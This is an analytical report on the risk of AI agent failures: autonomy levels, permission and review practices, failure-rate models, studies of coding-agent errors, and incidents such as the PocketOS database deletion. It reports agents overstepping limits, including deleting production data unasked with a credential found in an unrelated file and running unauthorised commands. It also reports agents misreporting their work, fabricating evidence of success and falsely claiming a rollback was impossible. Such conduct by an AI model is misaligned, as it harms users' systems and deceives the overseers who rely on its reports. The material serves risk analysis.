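A firm's exposure to agent failures depends on how much autonomy its agents have, as well as on how many tasks they do. Two firms whose agents do the same number of tasks can face very different risks if only one firm checks every step. Those checks can lower the failure rate, because a person can stop a mistake before it causes a failure. They can also make failures less severe, because an unsupervised agent can carry on for longer after a mistake.

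Most unattended work is brief. Anthropic measured the length of turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic says the decline may have come from an influx of new users or from people returning from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

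The length of a turn is an imperfect measure, since a faster model can do more damage in less time. Claude Code users also let it act without any approval more often as they gain experience, in about 20% of sessions for new users and more than 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and interrupting it, which can work well if they pay attention.

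Supervising agents gets harder as one person runs more of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents all day, often in several sessions at once. Constantin's *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* (2026) reports that GitHub's new Copilot app runs agents on several repositories in parallel. At Anthropic, agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

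The waiting shows that people still control much of the work. Firms also have a strong reason to give up some of that control, because an agent that waits four hours out of five could do far more if it did not have to ask. In some products, a person no longer has to start each task. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. For these agents, the time between human messages is a poor measure of autonomy, and their number of actions per day would be more informative.

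People also leave most of the detail to the agent. Anthropic used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in coding sessions. The company found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run, where a mistake can delete the wrong folder.

### What agents can change, and what they can't undo

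Agents that only read can do little direct damage. But AISI reports that action tools, which change files or other systems, rose from 24% (27% according to Digital Watch) to 65% of monthly tool downloads. Most action tools are for medium-stakes tasks.

In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls. Anthropic could not see safeguards that its customers had built elsewhere, so the true level of protection may be higher.

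Even at 0.8%, a million calls would include 8,000 irreversible actions. If agents make six times as many calls and the share stays the same, the number rises to 48,000. Many would be harmless, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. The classification also treats each call separately. Fifty edits that a user could undo one by one may still take days to fix if nobody notices them until other people have built on the result.

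People were also less involved in harder work, having some part in 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Approving hundreds of steps one by one is tedious, so the agents with the most opportunities to make mistakes tend to have the least supervision per action.

By summer 2026, users had given Claude Code broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. About 62% of users had at some point turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests.

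Nearly half of users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let the agent run certain commands without asking. 5% had allowed every command outright, and another 43% had rules that were effectively as broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets an agent do almost anything the user can, because a Python program can delete files, contact a database or start other programs.

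In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its plans for individuals and small teams. Auto mode relies on an automatic classifier to block risky actions instead of asking the user to approve each action. Its effect on exposure depends on what users did before. It removes human review for those who used to read every request, but adds a check for those who had turned off all checks. It also suspends the broadest standing rules, such as the one for Python. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did.

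Auto mode seems to increase the amount of work done. Among business customers who adopted it, users produced about 25% more pull requests, though keener users may also have been the first to switch. At the same failure rate per pull request, they would have about 25% more incidents. The rate would need to fall by about 20% to keep the number of incidents unchanged.

All these measures of autonomy come from one company's products, and the figures on reversibility date from early 2026. Anthropic reported in June that Claude sessions had moved from conversation towards long-running tasks, so the share of irreversible actions may have changed. In February, Anthropic concluded that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. If so, exposure to failures can grow without any new model, as people come to trust the ones they have.

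### Agents that do little, and agents that firms withdraw

Sceptics can reply that much of this deployment is shallow, because companies announce agents that hardly anyone uses and switch off others after a few bad weeks. If so, the number of firms with agents poorly predicts the number of incidents.

In the Sinch survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after putting it into service. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or risk to the brand. In 16% of cases, the firm could not work out what had gone wrong.

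However, the survey counts firms, so a firm that withdrew one of its thirty agents counts the same as a firm that withdrew its only one. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 36% of the enterprises had withdrawn an agent and still had agents in production, because 74% and 62% add up to 136%. In addition, 98% of the enterprises were increasing their spending on AI in 2026. For many of these firms, a rollback looks more like a setback with one product than a decision to abandon agents.

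Firms with the most mature governance were more likely to have rolled back agents, at 81%. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures sooner. That is plausible, but these firms may also have had more to withdraw because they deployed more agents or used them for riskier work. Sinch sells communications infrastructure and concluded that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success, so its interpretations need more caution than its counts.

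The first part of the objection, that many agents do little, is a good reason to distrust counts of firms and available tools. It is a much weaker reason to distrust counts of use, such as GitHub's 110 million and Atlassian's five million a day, because an idle agent opens no pull requests and makes no tool calls. The number of pull requests could still overstate useful work if people discarded most of what agents proposed. But in critical open-source code, AI World found that the share of contributions that were rejected fell as agents' share grew.

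Withdrawing an agent lowers exposure from that day on. But firms usually withdraw a live agent because something has already gone wrong, so the total should still include its incidents. A firm that replaces each failed agent with a new one could keep the same number of agents in service and still have regular incidents, if each new agent also causes one before the firm withdraws it.

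## How often agents fail, and whether better models and human review lower the rate

A failure rate is the number of incidents per task or per action, so it can't be calculated from a collection of incidents alone. Al Hasan and Biswas, for example, found their 547 safety failures on public issue trackers, which don't record successful tasks.

Most published figures also measure something short of an incident. An incident happens only when an agent makes a mistake it doesn't correct, tests and people miss it, and it does damage. Suppose 10% of tasks contain an uncorrected mistake, checks miss one in ten of those, and 2% of the missed mistakes do damage. The incident rate is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000 tasks. Better models mainly reduce the share of tasks with an uncorrected mistake, and human review mainly reduces the share of mistakes that checks miss.

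### How errors build up over a task

Suppose an agent has a chance q of making an uncorrected error at each step, and one such error is enough to spoil the task. The chance of getting through a single step safely is 1 − q. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all n steps is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance that the task fails = 1 − (1 − q)^n

| Steps in the task | q = 1% | q = 0.1% | q = 0.01% |
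|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% | 4.9% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right fails most 100-step tasks. To fail only 1% of them, it can make no more than about one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) modeled an agent as having a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks would succeed at 64% of two-hour tasks and 41% of four-hour tasks. Ord called the evidence for a constant rate only suggestive.

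Self-correction can greatly reduce failures, because q counts only the errors an agent doesn't repair. If an agent errs at 2% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten, q is 0.2%, and a 100-step task fails 18% of the time. Without the repairs it would fail 87% of the time. An agent can fix some errors by redoing the step, such as a test it set up wrongly, but others do their damage immediately, such as an email sent to the wrong customer.

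The formula is also inaccurate when steps are not independent. Suppose the agent never fails on the easy half of a firm's tasks and has a q of 2% on the hard half. The average is still 1% per step, but only 43% of 100-step tasks fail, compared with 63% if every task had a q of 1%, because the errors cluster in the hard tasks.

Ord and others later concluded from new data that an agent's chance of error falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant chance of error, can produce the same success rates, because agents fail sooner on the hard tasks and those still running are increasingly the easy ones.

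Zhao also tested whether a step stays equally difficult inside a longer task. A small open model worked through 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times each at 24 steps and eight times each at 48. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs at the shorter length, but in only 573 of 800 at the longer one. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the drop. A second small model showed an even bigger drop at greater lengths. If larger agents behave the same way on ordinary work, a firm that measures q in short trials will underestimate how often long tasks fail.

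*Beyond pass@1* (2026) provides some evidence of this with larger models. It compares the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models. The average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to 60% on medium ones, and for most of the models this drop was steeper than the formula predicts. The average was 51% on long tasks and levelled off at 52% on very long ones. The paper attributes the steep drop to agents that persist in an early mistake instead of recovering from it. That explanation works only if longer tasks make mistakes more frequent or harder to repair, because if the same number of mistakes clustered in fewer runs, more runs would succeed.

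### Complaints in 20,574 coding sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions of real work, rather than tests, from 1,639 code repositories. In these sessions, developers used agents inside a code editor or from the command line. A language model searched the logs for "misalignment", defined as a breakdown that led the developer to correct the agent or object. A second pass removed almost half the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

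| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit rule | 38.3% | Turned a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread the request | 27.0% | Built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Said an upload had succeeded when it had not |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Caused crashes or failed tests |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed a cache for a fault in one file |
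| Overreached | 10.2% | Took a question as permission to change code |
| Made an execution error | 2.9% | Ran a command with the wrong path |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some episodes fit more than one category. Overreach means doing more than the developer asked, such as adding infrastructure to a narrow task. An episode counts as breaking a rule only if the developer had stated the rule.

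There were 78 episodes for every 100 sessions. In 90.5% of them, the only harm was the developer's wasted effort and lost trust. Code or systems were damaged in 1,372 episodes, or about 7 per 100 sessions. The damage was hard to reverse in 11 of those, or 1 per 1,870 sessions. In those 11, agents did things such as publishing a release without confirmation or deleting work that the developer had not yet saved to the project's history.

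The logs show how an episode ended in only 9.3% of cases. In 91.5% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected; in 5.5%, the developer took over; and in 3.0%, the agent corrected itself. The last figure is a poor measure of agents' ability to correct themselves, because the data include only errors that developers objected to, and they would seldom object to one the agent had already fixed. Agents corrected a larger share of execution errors themselves, about 20%, probably because a failed command usually produces an error message at once. Developers were most likely to take over after overreach, perhaps because undoing the extra work is quicker than explaining what to remove.

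The figure of 78 per 100 sessions is far too high as an estimate of production incidents, since most of the episodes were annoyances. Even the 7 per 100 are mostly cases where code needed repair before work could continue. The data also miss some incidents, because a fault that reached production weeks later would not appear in the log, nor would one that a developer fixed without mentioning it. Private company projects are underrepresented because the sessions came from developers who had published them. The severity labels were the least reliable, matching the experts' judgment in only 64% of a sample.

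### Hidden errors in 1,794 command-line runs

An agent can appear to be working well long after its run has gone wrong. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs of command-line agents, covering 89 test tasks, seven models and three harnesses. A language model drafted notes on each run, and human annotators made the final decisions. For the 1,184 runs that failed, the annotators marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

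The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 and could no longer recover by about step 12, but the problem became visible only around step 16. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of the mistake came at step 23, when a command to save the work returned an error saying there was no project there.

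Zhao and colleagues traced 58% of decisive errors to information that the agent had or could have checked but ignored, forgot or misread, and 33% to a lack of knowledge or skill. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Agents responded to a warning sign before it was too late in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. A successful recovery typically took 5 steps.

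In 26% of the failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, which would have misled a supervisor. It usually did so after the run was beyond recovery. When the researchers tested automated supervision by showing a second model the beginning of a run and asking whether the run was already beyond recovery, the model identified at most 29% of those that were.

Two-thirds of the runs failed, but neither that figure nor the number of complaints is a production incident rate. The tasks came from a demanding benchmark, the models dated from 2025, and nobody could step in to help. The agents worked in isolated containers, where a failed task harmed no one. The timing result is more useful for live work, because it suggests that someone who waits for an error message will often intervene too late.

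### Unsafe but finished work in 6,560 runs

In *AgentS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested agents on office-style tasks such as producing a manual from a folder of files. They ran all 20 combinations of five models and four harnesses once on each of 328 cases. For each case, they defined in advance what counted as finishing the task and what counted as unsafe, such as leaking protected data. One program checked for the finished work, and another searched the records for unsafe actions.

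An unsafe signal appeared in 4,461 of the 6,560 runs (68.0%). In 4,344 of those 4,461 runs, the agent still completed the user's task. A manager who tracked only completed tasks would have seen a 94% success rate and missed nearly all the runs with an unsafe signal.

However, the researchers had planted malicious content in every case, for example in a file or a web page. The 68% is therefore the success rate of simulated attacks, and doesn't measure how often an agent leaks data or deletes files by accident. It also counts attempts at forbidden actions that had no effect. The study is relevant to accidents mainly because it shows that an agent can finish its task and do something harmful along the way, so a high completion rate doesn't mean a low failure rate.

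### Newer models on the same work

None of the three studies tested today's best models, and models improve quickly. If their failure rate falls faster than the amount of work grows, the argument's third premise is false and the number of incidents falls.

The improvement is large on a fixed set of tasks. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on the same 690 office tasks in a simulated workplace with email, a calendar and customer records. It counted any wrong action, such as emailing the wrong person, as a harmful side effect. GPT-4 Turbo caused harmful side effects in 22.3% of tasks, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so in 1.9%.

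A 91% fall is more than the 83% needed to offset the sixfold rise in agent pull requests on GitHub. But the improvement took more than two years, while pull requests rose sixfold in six months. The results are also for the best model available, and many firms use cheaper ones. Mistral Small 4, a cheap recent model, caused harmful side effects in 44.3% of tasks, twice the rate of GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen3.5 cost about a hundredth as much per task as Fable 5 and caused harm about eleven times as often.

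In Styles and Miller's data, failures were much rarer with Fable 5 than with GPT-4 Turbo, but the share that did harm rose from 58% to about 80%. About 154 of GPT-4 Turbo's 267 failures were harmful. Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures were harmful. These figures seem to conflict with Styles and Miller's claim that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways. A weak agent often gives up or gets stuck before it changes anything, while a strong one usually completes the task, even when it has misunderstood it.

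The real decline may also be smaller. The tasks have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, and a simulated inbox of 500 emails is much tidier than a real one. But Tang and colleagues also found a decline in real sessions, where episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of that decline may come from a shift towards command-line agents, which had fewer episodes per message.

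### One correct answer and consistent correctness

A model's best performance can improve faster than its consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant correctly across repeated tries. They could solve every family when given several chances, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

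These were single questions rather than agent tasks, and Kelly and colleagues built them from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception, which matters little to an agent that edits text files, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The percentages therefore don't carry over to everyday agent work, but even a low failure rate adds up when an agent repeats a task. If an agent succeeds 97% of the time at a daily job, and its failures are independent, it has only a 40% chance of getting through 30 days without one.

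*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports tests of agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs of each task. Newer models broke far fewer rules in simulated customer service, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. But models still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, and newer models were only slightly more consistent. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so.

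A firm can therefore lower one agent's failure rate much more cheaply than another's, even when the two rates start out the same. If one agent always fails at refunds in foreign currencies, the firm can find this out in testing and send those refunds to a person. If the other fails at random on 3% of all refunds, a successful test of one refund gives no assurance about the next.

### Longer and riskier work for better agents

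People rarely keep giving a better agent the same tasks, and if the new tasks are longer, the failure rate per task may not fall. By the step formula, an agent with a 1% error rate per step fails 39.5% of 50-step tasks. If a new model makes a tenth as many errors per step and its users give it tasks ten times as long, it fails 39.4% of them. Errors per step have still fallen by 90%, so the firm gets ten times as much work done for the same number of failed tasks.

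Riskier work can cause more incidents even if an agent makes the same number of mistakes. When an agent moves from a test system to production, for example, more of its mistakes do damage.

There is evidence that people are giving agents more freedom. Experienced Claude Code users skip approval more often than new users, and Anthropic found that in mid-2026 the share of command-line users who had written standing permissions was growing by about one percentage point a week.

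Developers tend to delegate broader tasks to command-line agents than to agents in code editors. Tang and colleagues counted fewer episodes per developer message at the command line (0.05) than in editors (0.13). But when command-line agents did damage, it reached outside systems in 7.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for agents in editors. It affected the wider project in 31.0% of cases, compared with 12.7%, for instance when an agent put the wrong page on a live website. The two groups used different agents for different work, so the comparison can't show that greater freedom caused the difference.

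None of this proves that people hand over riskier work because agents have improved. They may have become used to agents, or tired of clicking to approve their actions. A firm can also keep its agents on the same tasks and benefit from the lower failure rate. The reply to the optimists is strongest when applied to forecasts, because a 91% improvement on fixed tasks will not produce 91% fewer incidents if the tasks change.

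### Asking a person before the agent acts

In many agents, the harness shows the user a risky command and runs it only if the user approves. If users refuse a share c of the commands that would have caused an incident, the failure rate falls from p to p × (1 − c), so refusing half of those commands halves the rate.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task with an agent. Partway through, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. At that rate, human approval would prevent about one incident in seven. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

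The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers with a real customer database may be more attentive. Anthropic also used the experiment to promote its automatic alternative to manual approval. Still, data from real sessions suggest that manual approval misses serious harm. Among sessions with manual approval that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% contained production-level harm, such as deleted database rows, that the user had not explicitly requested. The rate across all sessions is probably much lower, since this figure covers only flagged ones.

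The 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't by itself show that users are careless, since a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. But dangerous commands are so rare that users get little practice at spotting them. If one command in 10,000 is dangerous and a developer reviews 100 each working day, they will see a dangerous one about every five months.

People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents before it starts work. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. Asking users to approve one plan may be more useful than asking them to approve a hundred individual commands. Reviewing a plan won't catch every mistake the agent makes while carrying it out, though, so the most dangerous commands still need a separate check.

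### Code review when output grows

In code review, a person judges the whole change rather than one command at a time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that this review allowed coding assistants to spread widely despite imperfect reliability. An agent that gets 90% of tasks right can be useful to a developer who checks its work, but unacceptable if it deals with customers without supervision.

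Developers discard much of the code that agents write. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final commits. Developers may have dropped much of the rest for reasons other than faults, so the figure doesn't show what share of faults they caught.

A reviewer can also have good reason to approve a bad change. Jarmak describes a short change that passes its tests, where the reviewer cannot tell whether the tests covered the behaviour that mattered. In a large codebase, neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system. The agent's own account is not good evidence that its work is correct. In one set of trials that Jarmak reports, a model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. Review also has to be able to stop a change, but some systems record a reviewer's objection and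 still let the change go ahead.

Reviewers were already short of time before agents arrived. To illustrate what happens if their hours stay fixed while output grows, suppose a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week for 80 pull requests, or half an hour each. If 2% of the pull requests contain a harmful fault and a half-hour review catches 60% of those faults, about 0.64 faults get through each week, or roughly one every 11 days.

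Now agents raise the output to 480 pull requests a week, with the same share of faults. If the team reviews 80 of them properly and merges the rest unread, 8.6 faults a week get through. Output has grown sixfold but missed faults have grown more than thirteenfold, so the failure rate per pull request has more than doubled, even though the quality of the agents' code hasn't changed.

Fixed review time also means that models have to improve more to keep the number of missed faults level. The share of faulty pull requests would have to fall by 83% if the team could review all 480 properly, but by 93% with 40 hours of review.

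The team can let fewer faults through by choosing which pull requests to review. If the riskiest 80 contain half of all the faults, reviewing those instead of a random 80 lets through 6.7 faults a week rather than 8.6. The team could also spend five minutes on each of the 480, but to match that result, the quick reviews would have to catch 30% of faults, half the share caught by reviews six times as long. The safest choice is to merge only reviewed work, since unmerged code can't bring down a website. Missed faults then stay at 0.64 a week, but output also stays at 80 pull requests a week, and the other 400 that the agents write each week pile up unused.

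## What a single agent failure can cost

When a mistake gets past tests and reviewers, the damage depends mostly on circumstances. The same mistake by an agent, such as deleting the wrong folder, might waste ten minutes of a developer's time or close a business for a day.

The severity of an agent failure depends mainly on five things: the agent's reach (or blast radius), how fast it acts, how long the error goes unnoticed, whether anyone can undo the action, and how many other people depend on the system. For example, if an agent enters wrong prices at 200 records a minute and someone notices after ten minutes, 2,000 records need correcting, compared with 20 if a person had been typing two a minute.

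A rough formula combines them:

cost of an incident = permanent losses + repair work + (businesses affected × hourly cost to each × hours until service returns)

Suppose a booking system serves 50 businesses, and an agent's mistake makes their records go missing. Each business loses $40 an hour until the records are restored. If that takes 30 hours, with $3,000 of repair work and no permanent losses, the incident costs $63,000. If it takes half an hour, with the same repair work, the incident costs $4,000. The agent's mistake is the same in both cases, so we could not predict the difference by studying the agent alone.

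### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gave the founder's account the next day. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gave the response from Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database.

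The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Crane posted on Saturday 25 April that it had happened the previous afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies that it happened on the Saturday.

The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. If it had stopped and reported the problem, the incident would have caused a delay of a few minutes. Crane says the agent's instructions included safety rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. However, the rule the agent later quoted named only destructive git commands, which alter a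 project's code history, so it didn't literally cover cloud storage. An approval step would have given stronger protection, provided the user read the request.

To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a digital key that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says he did not know it could also delete volumes. If PocketOS had kept the token somewhere the agent could not read, the agent probably could not have deleted the volume.

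A narrower token might also have prevented the deletion, but the two accounts conflict on whether Railway offered one. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, down to a token for one environment of one project, and admits that Railway's setup process made it easy to create a token with too much access. Railway is better placed to know. Apart from a login method for outside apps, though, the listed types limit where a holder can act rather than what it can do there. A token for the test environment would therefore have protected the live data, but one created to manage live domains might still have allowed someone to delete the live database.

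The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to send commands to Railway. In nine seconds, the request deleted the volume that held the live database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of the real cause, because a model can generate a plausible explanation for almost anything it has done.

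Nobody could have intervened in that time, so the loss depended on whether Railway let customers undo a deletion. Volumes deleted through its dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately and asked for no confirmation. Another customer had already lost a volume this way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent.

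PocketOS lost its backups along with the volume. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends exporting the database separately to guard against this. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. With a nightly export stored elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of bookings.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were gone from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. By Crane's account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, but PocketOS had loaded the old backup and its customers were working again, with large gaps in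 their records. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, less precisely describes a 30-hour outage.

PocketOS got its missing data back on Sunday 26 April. Both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover its recent data, which matches Crane's first post but not his later one. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data again. He explains that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also stores disaster backups at another site for every customer. PocketOS therefore recovered its data from a copy that its founder could not see.

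Half an hour of work ended a disruption that had lasted about two days. Once the volume was gone, a reliable way to reach someone who could restore it would have reduced the loss more than anything else. Other firms can't count on the same help, because Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views and the customer in the earlier thread was refused. Crane put no dollar figure on the damage, but most of it seems to have been lost business and emergency work by PocketOS and its customers.

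### Three other deletions

The data that Replit's agent deleted in July 2025 was also recovered. Al Hasan and Biswas note that the agent had run unauthorised commands. It told Jason Lemkin, the founder whose database it deleted, that a rollback was impossible, but a rollback restored the data. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding records that could be restored.

An incident at DataTalks.Club, a site for online data courses, resembled the one at PocketOS even more closely. According to its founder, Alexey Grigorev, in March 2026 Claude Code was helping him move a different website onto the same cloud infrastructure when it ran a command that destroyed the live course platform, including its database and automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about a day later. If the two websites had been on separate infrastructure,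 the command would not have affected the course platform.

The Swedish television case of October 2026 probably wasn't an agent failure like the others. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeated a claim from the newspaper *Aftonbladet*, based on unnamed sources, that a production company had let an agent into its server, where it deleted the edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* (2026) also reported the denial. TV4's investigation was not independent, but it is better evidence than the original claim because a named executive publicly backed it.

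The case still helps in judging severity. The raw footage survived, but the finished edit was lost, apparently through a person's mistake. Editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027. The loss was more lasting than anything PocketOS suffered. A deletion is more damaging when there is no backup, whether a person or an agent causes it.

### The 547 failures on GitHub

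Individual cases can't show how often failures are severe. The study by Al Hasan and Biswas covers many more failures, but its sample also has problems. Three language models voted on which of 16,586 issues from the trackers of 13 coding models and tools looked like safety failures. They selected 789, and human annotators confirmed 547. The researchers rated 326 of these, or nearly 60%, as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss.

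| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5, critical | Immediate, irreversible harm | Deleting 3,000 lines of working code |
| 4, high | Severe but recoverable, with extensive manual repair | Inventing a history of code changes to hide errors |
| 3, medium | Silent degradation | Disabling security logic to get past failing tests |
| 2, low | Code that is harder to maintain | Restructuring code for no good reason |
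| 1, negligible | Trivial matters of style | Untidy formatting |

The annotators rated 150 incidents a 5 and 176 a 4. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The developer said this had compromised 23 days of work. If a day of work cost $500, the loss would be $11,500.

The scores don't correspond to dollar amounts, however. The $2,400 cloud bill received a 5 even though it built up over six months. The PocketOS deletion would arguably get a 4 because Railway recovered the data, yet it disrupted many businesses at once. Al Hasan and Biswas recorded direct financial loss in 48 incidents. In most of the others, the harm was presumably time or lost work, and few reports gave a dollar figure for it.

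Severity also varied with the task. About 65% of the failures in bug fixing were of high or critical severity, as were 68% of those in setup and configuration. More than half of the failures in documentation and optimisation were of medium severity or lower. An agent that fixes bugs or configures systems has to change things that already work, so its mistakes can do more damage.

The 60% figure almost certainly overstates how often failures are severe, because people are more likely to file a public report about losing three weeks of work than about a clumsy variable name. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures, of which 100 are severe. If users report 30% of the severe failures and 2% of the rest, the tracker receives 30 reports of severe failures and 18 of minor ones. About 63% of the reports would describe severe failures, although only 10% of all failures were severe.

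Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that issue trackers over-represent severe, visible failures. This bias could be large, since only 11 of the 16,118 episodes in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied involved damage that was hard to reverse.

Companies often deal with their failures privately, and Al Hasan and Biswas expect public trackers to underrepresent them. A large company is more likely than a hobbyist to lose millions from one bad command, and it has more reason to keep the loss quiet. So the study could miss the most expensive incidents even while exaggerating the share that are severe.

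### Why a few incidents can dominate the average

The last part of the severity formula is a product, so the worst incidents are those where several things go wrong together. Suppose a typical incident costs $100. The number of businesses affected, the hourly cost to each and the hours until recovery each have an independent one in ten chance of being ten times larger than usual. Ignoring repair work and permanent losses gives this distribution:

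| Factors ten times larger | Share of incidents | Cost of each incident | Share of total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | $100 | 11% |
| One | 24.3% | $1,000 | 35% |
| Two | 2.7% | $10,000 | 39% |
| Three | 0.1% | $100,000 | 15% |

In this invented example, incidents cost $686 on average, nearly seven times the cost of a typical incident, and 2.8% of incidents account for 54% of the total cost. Any system where independent factors multiply will tend to produce a similar pattern.

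In practice, the three factors are probably not independent. A payment system has many dependents and a high cost per hour, so both factors tend to be large in the same incident. In the extreme case, where all three are always large together, 10% of incidents cost $100,000 and the average exceeds $10,000. Firms may partly offset this by better protecting their most important systems.

By the same arithmetic, severity is easier to reduce than the failure rate. If fast recovery eliminated every tenfold delay, the average cost in the table would fall from $686 to $361, although 90% of incidents would cost the same as before. Limiting all three factors would cut the average by 85%, to $100, just enough to offset a sixfold increase in agents' work if the failure rate stayed the same.

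### Cheap limits on damage and where they fail

On an optimistic view, firms can get much of this reduction without better models, because the necessary measures are mostly ones that system administrators used long before agents existed. Railway, for example, added a 48-hour delay to its API within four days of the PocketOS deletion.

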